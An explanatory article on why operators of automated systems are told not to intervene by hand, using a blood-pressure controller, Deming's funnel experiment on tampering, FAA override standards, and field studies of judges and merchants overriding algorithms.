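# Why operators are told not to intervene by hand in automated systems, and how design can reduce the need

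## What manual intervention is, and what the advice against it says

Manual intervention is any action by an operator that changes what an automated system is doing or has decided. The operator is whoever is responsible for the running system, such as a reactor operator, a pilot, an engineer on call for a web service, a manager whose software sets prices, or a person who has given an AI agent a task. Most of these people have controls they could use, and many are told not to use them unless certain conditions hold.

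Suppose a nurse is caring for a patient in septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse. A computer sets the rate of a pump delivering norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Guidelines put the target for mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, at 65 mmHg, give or take 5. Over a few minutes the reading falls from 66 to 62 to 59, and the nurse has to decide whether to follow an instruction not to intervene or adjust the pump by hand.

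The controller in this example is still experimental. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) built one and tested it in simulation, on a bench rig and in two pigs. But the nurse's problem is an ordinary one. The patient may be getting worse, or the last increase in the drug may not have taken effect yet. The catheter tip may be lying against the artery wall, which weakens the signal. Or someone may have lowered the bed without lowering the pressure sensor, in which case the reading is too low and the patient is fine. Turning up the pump would help if the patient is getting worse but do harm if the sensor is too high, and the nurse can't tell which is true from the number on the screen.

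### The feedback loop and its supervisor

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), a rulebook of the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own a function that a person used to carry out. Much of it works by feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the target that someone has set, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Then it measures again. Software can run on the same principle: Kubernetes' *Controllers*, part of the documentation for a system that runs programs across many machines, uses the thermostat to explain how its controllers compare the state that engineers asked for with the state they have, and act on the difference. (Some automated systems have no such loop. A program that recommends a price or flags a loan application just produces a decision, and the operator's choice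 is whether to let it stand.)

The blood-pressure controller uses the most common formula for the correction step, known as proportional-integral-derivative or PID control:

u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(t) dt + K_d · de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between the target and the reading, and u is the output, which in the pigs was the infusion rate. The first term grows with the present gap. The second adds up the gap over time, so the correction grows if the patient is not responding. The third depends on how fast the gap is changing, and it reduces the correction as the pressure nears the target. The three constants K set the weight of each term.

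A drifting reading is poor evidence that a loop has stopped working. In their simulation, Sriram and colleagues set the controller's three constants to 0.3, 0.014 and 0.01. If the pressure stays 6 mmHg below target for a minute, the first term contributes 1.8 throughout and the third contributes nothing, because the gap is not changing. The second term climbs from zero to about 5, so by the end of the minute the controller is pushing nearly four times as hard as it was at the start. A nurse who watches only the pressure does not see this, and a dose given by hand at that point adds to a correction that is already growing. The simulated pressure also carried random noise with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, so roughly one reading in ten would be more than 5 mmHg off target even with nothing wrong.

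The loop's only information about the patient is the pressure reading, so it cannot detect when that reading is wrong. If the sensor sits too high, the controller will bring the displayed pressure to 65 and hold the real pressure above it. Bad readings are not rare. Sriram and colleagues cite a study of cardiovascular surgery in which 30.7% of patients had an underdamped signal, a distortion that arises in the fluid-filled tubing, and systolic readings (the peak of each beat) were 28.5 mmHg too high on average. They add that human operators are often the only safeguard against misplaced or miscalibrated sensors, since a clinician can see that the reading does not match the patient's condition.

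The operator no longer adjusts the pump every minute or two, but still has a job, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control. The operator sets goals from time to time, and the computer runs a continuous loop to meet them. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists Sheridan's five steps for the supervisor: plan the task, teach it to the computer, monitor the result, intervene, and learn for next time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, had described the operator's remaining job more bluntly as monitoring or taking over.

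### Adjustment, override and halt

Intervening covers several different acts, and the case against them is not equally strong.

An adjustment changes a setting while the system keeps running. The nurse might raise the target from 65 to 70, or lower the maximum infusion rate, and the controller would still choose every dose. Factories depend on such adjustments. *Distributed intelligence in industrial and automotive cyber–physical systems* gives the example of an operator who enters new values on a machine so that the assembly line can make a new product, and distinguishes this from an expert remotely taking complete control of a robotic arm to carry out a repair.

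Taking control of the arm is an override, in which the operator replaces one of the system's decisions or actions with their own. The nurse would override the pump by switching it to manual and picking a rate. An override can also be much smaller, such as when a manager replaces one price set by the software but leaves it to price everything else in the shop.

A halt stops the system, or puts it into a safe state, without anyone taking over its task. The safe state depends on the process. Cutting off norepinephrine abruptly could kill a patient in shock, so Sriram and colleagues suggest that the pump respond to equipment faults by falling back to a fixed rate within set limits and sounding loud alarms. A button that put the pump into the same mode would let the nurse halt the controller.

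An operator who overrides an automated system has to make that particular decision better than the system would, using the information available. Halting the system is easier to justify, because the operator only has to be right that continuing is worse than stopping, and a mistaken halt usually causes delay and lost output. This holds only when there is a safe state to stop in. An airliner in flight cannot pause, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft. Adjustments look like the mildest interventions, and their effects are easy to underrate because the new setting also applies to every later decision, often long after the reason for it has gone.

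Any of these acts can be ad hoc, meaning that the operator decides on the spot instead of following a procedure set in advance. A nurse who switches to manual because a pressure reading looks odd is overriding the controller ad hoc, while one who switches because a protocol requires it whenever two readings disagree by a stated amount is overriding it by procedure. Tsamados and colleagues make a related distinction between human decisions that the designers planned for, such as approving a certain type of action, and those that an irregular situation forces on the operator. Irregular situations need not lead to ad hoc interventions, since an organisation can decide beforehand what its staff should do when the system meets a situation it wasn't designed for. A common choice is to halt the system.

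How much an operator can intervene depends on the system's design. The 2003 edition of the FAA standard lists ten levels of automation. At a middle level, the system acts only after the operator approves. At the next level, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action. At the level above that, it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, so the operator can't prevent the action but can reverse it if it is reversible.

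### The advice in its usual form

Operators are usually advised to intervene only when a specified condition holds, and are hardly ever told not to intervene at all. If the automation's output is wrong, the usual advice is to repair the system as well as the output.

Sometimes operators may intervene by hand under only one condition. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* describes a simulated space capsule, used in psychology experiments, in which automatic controls regulate oxygen, carbon dioxide, air pressure and temperature. The operator takes over one of the four only when its automation fails. Instructions for real systems follow the same pattern. In 1979 US regulators told reactor operators not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them running would make the plant unsafe. Google requires changes to its live services to go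 through automation or software checks, with an audited emergency route for the rest.

A condition for intervening is only useful if the operator can tell, at the time, whether it holds. "The automation has failed" works when a warning light comes on. It is almost useless to the nurse, whose controller may be working perfectly on a false reading. "The reading disagrees with a cuff on the other arm" would be more useful there. "Intervene if something seems wrong" is barely a condition, because the operator still has to judge whether to intervene.

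The misplaced sensor illustrates the advice about repair. Suppose it reads 8 mmHg too low, so the controller gives too much of the drug. The nurse can switch to manual and choose a lower rate, but that solves the problem only until the controller takes over again. Moving the sensor to the right height corrects every dose from then on. The nurse may well need to do both, and the override comes first if the patient is in danger. The advice warns against overriding the controller without fixing the sensor, and then doing the same on the next shift.

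The advice against manual intervention is based on four risks. Adjusting a process that was varying only by chance can make it vary more. People who override a system's decisions often make worse ones. Under time pressure, an operator can misdiagnose a fault and turn off the equipment that is containing it. And a manual change may leave no record, so the next person works from a wrong understanding of the system.

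These drawbacks are reasons to avoid unnecessary interventions, but a low intervention rate is not good in itself. The rate will also be very low when a controller has a bad sensor and the nurse has stopped checking.

### The design tradition on the other side

An older and equally respectable body of advice starts from the operator's right to step in. One of its founding texts is *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), which Charles Billings wrote at NASA. Billings starts from US regulations, which hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant the pilot nearly unlimited authority to secure it. He argues that the pilot must therefore actually be in command. To command, a person must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, they must have information about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves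 predictably.

Billings did not think that pilots were more reliable than machines. In the same report, he called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents and asked that automated systems monitor the pilot too. He argued for keeping a person in charge because aircraft and weather produce situations that no designer foresaw, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, and because people can reason through a new problem where a program cannot. His claim about programs was based on the computers of 1991, but the point about responsibility does not depend on how good the computer is.

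The FAA's standard turned this philosophy into requirements. It covers systems the agency buys and runs for itself, such as air traffic control, but not the design of airliners. The 2016 edition says that an automated system "should" allow for manual override, and that automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". In standards, "shall" is binding and "should" is a recommendation, so the user's command role has firmer protection than manual override. The reasons, according to the 2003 edition, are that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail. That edition also says that automation should not be able to veto the user's actions, except when the user has no time to decide. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it calls for automation to do no more than suggest a preferred option.

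In a later, more specific draft, *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) proposed that override and backup controls "shall" be available for automation that is critical to the system's integrity, and whenever the user has to operate outside normal tolerances. They also wanted operators to be able to delegate a function to the automation and take it back.

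The standard and the advice against intervening are mostly compatible, because the standard covers what an operator must be able to do and the advice covers when to do it. The 2003 edition of the FAA's text also allows for guidance on when to intervene. It says that operating procedures and company policies should guide the use of automation, and that training should cover the conditions under which automation becomes unreliable.

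Some conflict remains. The same edition leaves the final decision about whether to use the automation with the user, and an instruction that permits override only under named conditions takes part of that decision away from the person who will answer for the result. The FAA standard of 2016 also describes a practical difficulty: people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it, and less active involvement can slow their responses in an emergency and, over the years, weaken their skills. An operator who has followed the advice for a decade may therefore be less able to act well when one of the named conditions occurs.

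## Why adjusting a stable process makes it worse

Anything that people measure repeatedly gives results that vary. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories, sorted this variation by its cause. Chance variation comes from many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in raw material or in how someone reads a gauge. Other variation has what Shewhart called an assignable cause, which is a particular problem, such as a worn part, that someone can usually find and fix. A process is stable when all its variation is due to chance.

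*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) explains that people may ignore a real fault because they take it for chance variation, or react to chance variation as if it were a fault. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called the second mistake tampering.

In the blood-pressure simulation by Sriram and colleagues, the random noise of 3 mmHg was chance variation, whereas a sensor at the wrong height would be an assignable cause. A nurse who turned the pump up after every low reading and down after every high one would mostly be reacting to noise. These unnecessary corrections would do harm because they don't cancel out over a shift, and Deming used a funnel and some marbles to show why.

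### The funnel experiment

Deming credited the experiment to Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation. Georgantzas and Orsini describe it in *Tampering Dynamics*. A stand holds a funnel above a sheet of paper with a target on it. Someone drops a marble through the funnel, marks where it comes to rest, and repeats this many times. The marble never stops in quite the same place. Between drops, the person follows one of four rules:

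1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Correct in full. If the marble stopped 2 cm to the right of the target, move the funnel 2 cm to the left of where it is now.
3. Mirror the last drop. If the marble stopped 2 cm to the right of the target, put the funnel 2 cm to the left of the target, wherever it was before.
4. Follow the last drop, by moving the funnel to wherever the marble stopped.

A marksman who moves the sights after every shot is using full correction. Georgantzas and Orsini also give the example of a conference room where each person who comes in feels too hot or too cold and changes the thermostat. They compare mirroring to an arms race, in which each side reacts only to the other's last move. Following the last drop resembles on-the-job training in which each new employee learns from the previous one, so small mistakes accumulate.

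Suppose that chance pushes six marbles off the funnel's aim by +2, −1, +2, +1, −1 and −1 centimetres, counting only left-right movement, with positive numbers to the right. The table shows where each marble stops under each rule, including a milder rule that corrects half of each error.

| Drop | Left alone | Half correction | Full correction | Mirroring | Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
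| 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | +4 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Average squared error | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 7.2 |

The first marble dropped through the funnel lands 2 cm to the right of the target, so a person moves the funnel 2 cm to the left. Chance then pushes the second marble 1 cm to the left, and it lands 3 cm from the target. It would have landed 1 cm away if nobody had moved the funnel. Placing the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side, produces wider and wider swings. Placing it over the spot where the last marble landed lets the marbles wander off to one side.

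### Where the extra variance comes from

Six drops are too few to rank the rules reliably, but algebra gives the variance to expect under each. Let a be the funnel's position and y the place where the marble stops, both measured from the target, and let e be the chance error, so that y = a + e on every drop. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s². If the funnel stays over the target, a is always zero and the variance of y is s².

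Full correction subtracts the last result from the funnel's position:

a(next) = a − y = a − (a + e) = −e

y(next) = e(next) − e

The last marble's error would not have affected where the next one landed. By correcting for it, the person adds that error to the next result with its sign reversed. Each result now contains two independent errors, and the variances of independent errors add, so the variance doubles from s² to 2s². The standard deviation, which measures the typical miss, rises by about 41%.

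Mirroring gives y(next) = −y + e(next), and following gives y(next) = y + e(next). Under both rules, each result includes the whole of the previous one plus a new error, so the variance after t drops is t·s² and grows for as long as the person keeps adjusting. After 100 drops, the typical miss is ten times what it would have been with the funnel left alone. Mirroring did worse than following in the table only because of the particular errors in that run.

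*The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) reports an earlier analysis in which mirroring produced about three times as much spread as following the last drop. That is compatible with the equal variances above if the analysis measured spread around each run's own average. A run that follows the last drop tends to stay on one side of the target, so its average shifts to that side too, and spread around that average leaves out much of the distance from the target.

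Correcting only a fraction g of each error does less damage. The funnel's next position is

a(next) = a − g·y = (1 − g)·a − g·e

Once the process settles down, the variance of the funnel's position, A, is the same from one drop to the next, so A = (1 − g)²·A + g²·s². Solving this gives A = g·s²/(2 − g). The chance error on the next drop adds another s², for a total of

variance of y = 2s²/(2 − g)

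Correcting a tenth of each error raises the variance by about 5%, and correcting half raises it by 33%. At g = 1 the formula gives the 2s² of full correction. Beyond that the variance rises steeply, to 4s² at g = 1.5, and grows without limit as g approaches 2. An operator can easily push g above 1 by underestimating how strongly the control acts.

Delay makes matters worse. If the person sees each result one drop late and still corrects it in full, the variance grows without limit instead of doubling. A nurse who gives more of a drug before the last increase has taken effect runs the same risk.

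### Control charts, and a test with a catapult

If most deviations call for no response, operators need a way to recognise the ones that do. Shewhart devised the control chart for this purpose, first sketching it in a memorandum of May 1924. The operator plots each result in order and draws limits above and below the average, usually three standard deviations from it. The operator acts only when a point falls outside the limits, and then looks for a cause rather than moving the controls to compensate.

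The limits are a compromise between Shewhart's two mistakes. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that if the process is stable and its results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one result in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. Keeping false alarms this rare makes the chart slower to show a real change. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 44 results to show it, compared with about two for a shift of three standard deviations.

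Shraim used a control chart to measure tampering in a class on quality improvement. A team of three students fired a ball from a tabletop catapult and recorded how far it went. They first launched the ball repeatedly without changing anything. Then Shraim asked them to hit a target at 80 inches and let them adjust the catapult between launches, such as by changing how far they stretched the rubber band. Before the final round, the students agreed to hold the catapult steady and release it the same way each time, and they made no adjustments during the round.

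The distance between the control limits was 11.1 inches when the students left the catapult alone and 28.1 inches when they aimed at the target. With the steadier technique it was 8.9 inches. These results come from one team on one occasion. Practice may explain some of the improvement in the last round, but not the wider limits in the middle round, because practice should have made the launches more consistent.

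The students did worse than the funnel's full-correction rule predicts. Shraim calculated the limits from the differences between consecutive launches. Exact full correction makes those differences about 1.7 times as large, which would have put the limits about 19 inches apart. The students probably overshot because they had to guess how much changing the rubber band or the elevation would alter the distance.

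In the first round, one launch of 74 inches fell below the chart's lower limit of 76.5, and Shraim traced it to a slip during the launch. The round's average was about 82 inches, too far from 80 to be chance over some 25 launches. If the students had wanted to hit 80, a single adjustment of 2 inches would have been justified, because it would have corrected the average of many launches, which contains much less noise than any one of them.

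### MacGregor's objection

The funnel stays where it is unless someone moves it, and each marble's error is unrelated to the next. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control increases variance under these conditions. But he argued that they do not often occur in the continuous process industries, such as chemicals, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. Leaving a process alone is best only if its average stays constant. If the average drifts, today's error helps predict tomorrow's, which a correction can then partly remove.

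The disagreement is partly about what tampering means. University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment*, a page of course material, quotes Deming's definition of tampering as "action on the system without action on the fundamental cause of the trouble". Taken literally, that covers every thermostat, because a thermostat adjusts the heating without fixing a draughty window. Yet a house is more comfortable with a thermostat than without one. The funnel's algebra supports the narrower meaning, which is adjusting a stable process in response to chance.

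Even a small drift makes the results much more variable over time if nobody adjusts the funnel. Suppose the chance error has standard deviation s, and after every drop the point under the funnel shifts by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1s. Nobody could see a shift that small in a single result, but the shifts accumulate. The variance after t drops is s² + 0.01·t·s², which reaches 2s² after 100 drops and 5s² after 400.

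Correcting a fraction g of each error now has a benefit as well as a cost. The same steps as before, with the drift added, give

variance of y = s²·(2g + 0.01)/(g·(2 − g))

The variance is smallest, at about 1.1s², when g is about 0.095. Full correction gives 2.0s², almost the same as on the stable process. So the best policy is to correct every error, but by less than a tenth of its size. The fraction doesn't have to be precise, since halving or doubling it raises the variance only to about 1.13s².

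The best fraction depends on how large the drift is compared with the noise. If the two are equal, it is about 0.62. If there is hardly any noise, it is close to 1, and the instinct to correct in full is right. An operator can't estimate this ratio from the latest reading. Estimating it takes a long record of the process, which is a good reason to set the fraction before the shift starts. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) similarly argues that the best control scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds, and what errors and adjustments cost.

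In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) studied how operators at a General Electric polymer resin plant controlled the viscosity of each batch by changing the amount of catalyst. The errors were not independent. If one batch came out too thick, the next was more likely to be too thick as well, because some material always stayed in the reactor between batches and the plant reused its solvents.

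In 1988 the typical error under skilled operators was 4.15 units, around a target of 100. Vander Wiel and colleagues estimated that it would have been 6.00 if the operators had always added the standard 50 gallons. The operators' adjustments therefore cut the error by about 30%. A fixed rule would have cut it further, to an estimated 2.96. The rule sets the next batch's departure from 50 gallons at 0.8 times the last batch's departure, minus 0.4 gallons for every unit by which the last batch was too viscous.

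The plant then installed the rule. In a sample from 1989, the measured error was 3.48, even though the process had become more variable. A constant 50 gallons of catalyst would have given an estimated error of 8.62. The estimates assume that each extra gallon raises viscosity by 1.5 units. The comparison is between two periods at one plant, but the gap is large, and the rule used only information that the operators also had.

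The plant's old rule of thumb put the effect of a gallon at 0.75 units, half the later estimate. Anyone who used it to cancel an error in full would have made twice the adjustment needed. This corresponds to g = 2, at which the variance of an otherwise stable process grows without limit.

### When each adjustment has a cost

Moving a funnel costs nothing, but adjusting a machine tool may mean stopping production, which costs about the same whether the change is large or small. Correcting a tenth of every error would then be wasteful. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins worked out the best policy for this case in 1963, and *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) extends it to processes with two measurements and two controls.

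The operator, or a computer, forecasts how far off target the next result will be. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest deviation and the previous forecast, and for the drifting funnel the best weight on the latest deviation is the same 0.095. While the forecast stays within a band around the target, called the dead band, nobody adjusts the process. When it leaves the band, one adjustment cancels the whole forecast deviation.

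On paper this looks like a control chart, but the width of the band comes from costs and not from a test of whether something unusual has happened. Suppose that being off target costs k times the square of the deviation, that each adjustment costs C, and that the forecast typically moves by d from one result to the next. For bands that are wide compared with d, the best half-width is approximately

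L = (6·C·d²/k)^(1/4)

If one adjustment of the drifting funnel costs as much as ten drops that each miss by one standard deviation, the best band extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the target, and the funnel needs adjusting roughly every 80 drops. The variance is about 1.2s², compared with 1.1s² for correcting a little after every drop. The band therefore keeps most of the benefit of control with about one eightieth of the adjustments. Its width grows with the fourth root of the adjustment cost, so adjustments have to become sixteen times as expensive before the width doubles.

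Del Castillo and Göb describe two further results that matter when a person makes the adjustments. The dead band should widen near the end of a production run, because less production remains to benefit from a correction. A dead band is also best when the person can't set the control exactly, even if adjustments cost nothing. An imprecise correction adds error, so it is worth making only when the deviation is large enough.

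### Fixing the rule in advance

The funnel experiment is a reason to work out corrections beforehand from a long record instead of deciding on one after each result. For a stable process, the resulting rule is to do nothing until a point crosses a control limit. For a drifting process, it is to make a small correction every time, or a larger one at the edge of a dead band. A computer can apply any of these rules more consistently than a person who has just seen a bad reading. The rule can still be wrong, and badly tuned industrial controllers do give operators reason to step in, but the remedy is to change the rule.

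Automatic correction can also conceal a fault. Vander Wiel and colleagues quote a warning from MacGregor that automatic controls might be "bandaids" over problems in the process that engineers ought to fix. At the polymer plant, the new rule offset about three quarters of any sudden shift, so someone who watched only the viscosity would have seen little of it. But because the engineers knew the rule exactly, they could calculate how the results should vary if nothing had changed. They added a chart that added up small deviations from that pattern and gave an alarm when the total grew too large.

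Some alarms led the engineers to a faulty valve that left catalyst in the feed line. Other alarms coincided with problems in removing heat from the reactors, and the plant reprogrammed its temperature control and began a major rebuild of the heat-exchange system. If the operators had still been choosing the amount of catalyst by judgement, the engineers would have had no fixed rule for calculating the expected pattern, and would have found it harder to tell a change in the process from a change in how someone was adjusting it.

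## What happens when people overrule automated decisions

The funnel's algebra applies to an operator who sees only the readings that the system also has, but operators often know more. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record. The broken leg is private information, which means something relevant that the person knows and the automated system does not.

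A broken leg is decisive and anyone can check it, but most of what operators know beyond the system's data is weaker evidence. For example, a judge notices that a defendant gave no telephone number, or a fashion buyer suspects that a style of boot is becoming less popular. Some of these hints are worth acting on and others are noise, so whether overrides help depends on how well people can tell them apart and how often the system is wrong.

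### When overriding pays

Suppose that a system makes the wrong decision in a share p of cases. The operator overrides a share h of the wrong decisions and a share f of the right ones. Overriding a wrong decision gains G on average, and overriding a right one loses L. The average benefit per decision is

p·h·G − (1 − p)·f·L

which is positive only if

h/f > (1 − p)·L/(p·G)

The ratio h/f measures how well the operator distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones. Suppose G and L are equal, and an operator overrides 60% of the system's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones, so h/f is 6. The table shows the results over 1,000 decisions for a system that is wrong 5% of the time and for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

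| Per 1,000 decisions | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the operator | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the operator fixes | 30 | 6 |
| Right decisions the operator spoils | 95 | 99 |
| Errors with the operator | 115 | 103 |
| h/f needed to break even | 19 | 99 |

The operator adds errors in both cases because most of the decisions available to override are right. Improving the system hardly helps if the operator keeps overriding it. The system's errors fall from 50 to 10, but the final number of errors falls only from 115 to 103, and the operator causes 99 of those. An operator who overrides right and wrong decisions at these rates would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than one time in seven.

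Operators therefore need stronger grounds to override better automation, as long as their judgement stays the same. But their judgement may change as the system improves. If engineers remove the system's obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, which would lower h. If the remaining mistakes are mostly cases like the broken leg, which no amount of data about cinema habits would reveal, h may rise.

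The stakes matter as much as the error rate. A needless halt, for example, often does much less harm than a missed mistake. If missing a mistake does 50 times as much harm as a needless override, the ratio needed at p = 1% drops from 99 to about 2, and the same operator does a lot of good.

Operators can also demand stronger evidence before they act. Suppose an operator's suspicion of each decision is a noisy score, with the same bell-shaped spread for right and wrong decisions. If the operator overrides 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, then wrong decisions score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and if all errors matter equally, this operator does best by overriding only the most suspicious 1% of decisions, or about 10 in 1,000 instead of 125. Roughly six of those overrides would fix an error and three or four would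 create one, so total errors would fall from 50 to about 47. With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the best policy is to override about one decision in 5,000.

### The outcomes nobody sees

To apply the condition, an organisation has to know how often its overrides are right, which it can seldom tell from its records. When a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended for release, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. When a shop cuts a price, it doesn't learn how much it would have sold at the old one. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because outcomes appear only for the option that someone chose, and people choose for reasons that may be connected to the outcome.

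Ignoring the problem can make either the algorithm or the judges look better than they are. Suppose most of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended for release and judges released behaved well. The algorithm may have made good recommendations, or the judges may have spotted the dangerous defendants among those it recommended and kept them in jail.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and criminal record and recommends release or detention, but judges can override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016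 and March 2020, the 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm just because she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

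Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. But the court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for these defendants against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. They repeated this for a range of scores. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the algorithm.

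Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rates. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% went on to some form of misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random, though that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The 90% figure is more certain, with a standard error of 6 points, and it barely changed when the researchers used different methods to extend the trend.

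Different aims do not seem to explain the judges' results. Judges who cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, for example, might have accepted more missed dates to reduce violent crime. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it.

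The algorithm in this court was a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well overrode it about as often as judges who did badly, so they can't have done better by overriding it less. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference either. The only background that did was police work, with former officers less likely to be among the better judges.

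Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. Relative to the algorithm, the first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points, while the others lowered it by 1.5. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

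The stronger and weaker judges used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people with an officer's warning on file, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones put more weight on race.

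The weaker judges also did something close to tampering. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release. Such cases are shocking but rare, and a judge can learn almost nothing from them about the next defendant. In the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate did not measurably change. Across all the judges, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

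These findings make it hard to set one rule for a whole court, because banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make a few judges' decisions worse. The court can't just exempt the better judges, since even three and a half years of cases were too few to grade individual judges reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges relied on and teaching the other judges which facts matter.

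Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### Parts with no sales history

A company can solve the selection problem more directly by ignoring some of its staff's overrides at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, did this with a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had built a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores, using forecasts based on local car registrations, weather and each product's history. Its buyers rejected more than half of the removals,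 according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article from Kushwaha's university, George Mason. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers in some stores and the tool in a random selection of others, for more than 30,000 products.

Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The net effect was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

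A new part has no sales record, so the tool has little to base a forecast on and is wrong more often. The buyers could also learn about demand from the original manufacturers, whom they talked to all the time. As George Mason University explains, car dealers handle replacement parts during a car's warranty period and get them from these manufacturers, who therefore learn which parts are in demand before an independent retailer can. This explanation comes from interviews and the experiment did not test it, but it fits the override condition. For new parts, p was high and the buyers had a good way to spot the mistakes. For a part that had been on the shelves for ten years, the tool already had the sales history, and talking to a supplier would have added little.

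The buyers also overrode decisions about parts that weren't new. If the retailer had let them veto only the removal of new parts, it could have kept the 23% gain and avoided the losses on everything else.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Merchants could adjust the demand forecast before it went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still decided how much to stock. The paper reports that profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation.

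A merchant's change can help only if it removes more error than it adds. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the change that the merchant makes to it. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

The covariance is negative when the merchant tends to push the forecast down where it was too high and up where it was too low. The adjustments reduce the variance only if

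cov(ε, η) < −½·var(η)

So a merchant with real but weak private information can still make the forecast worse, because the noise in the merchant's changes can outweigh the benefit of the information. In the experiment, however, the merchants' changes reduced variance by a net 1,768 units or so. They added about 2,361 units and removed about 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors.

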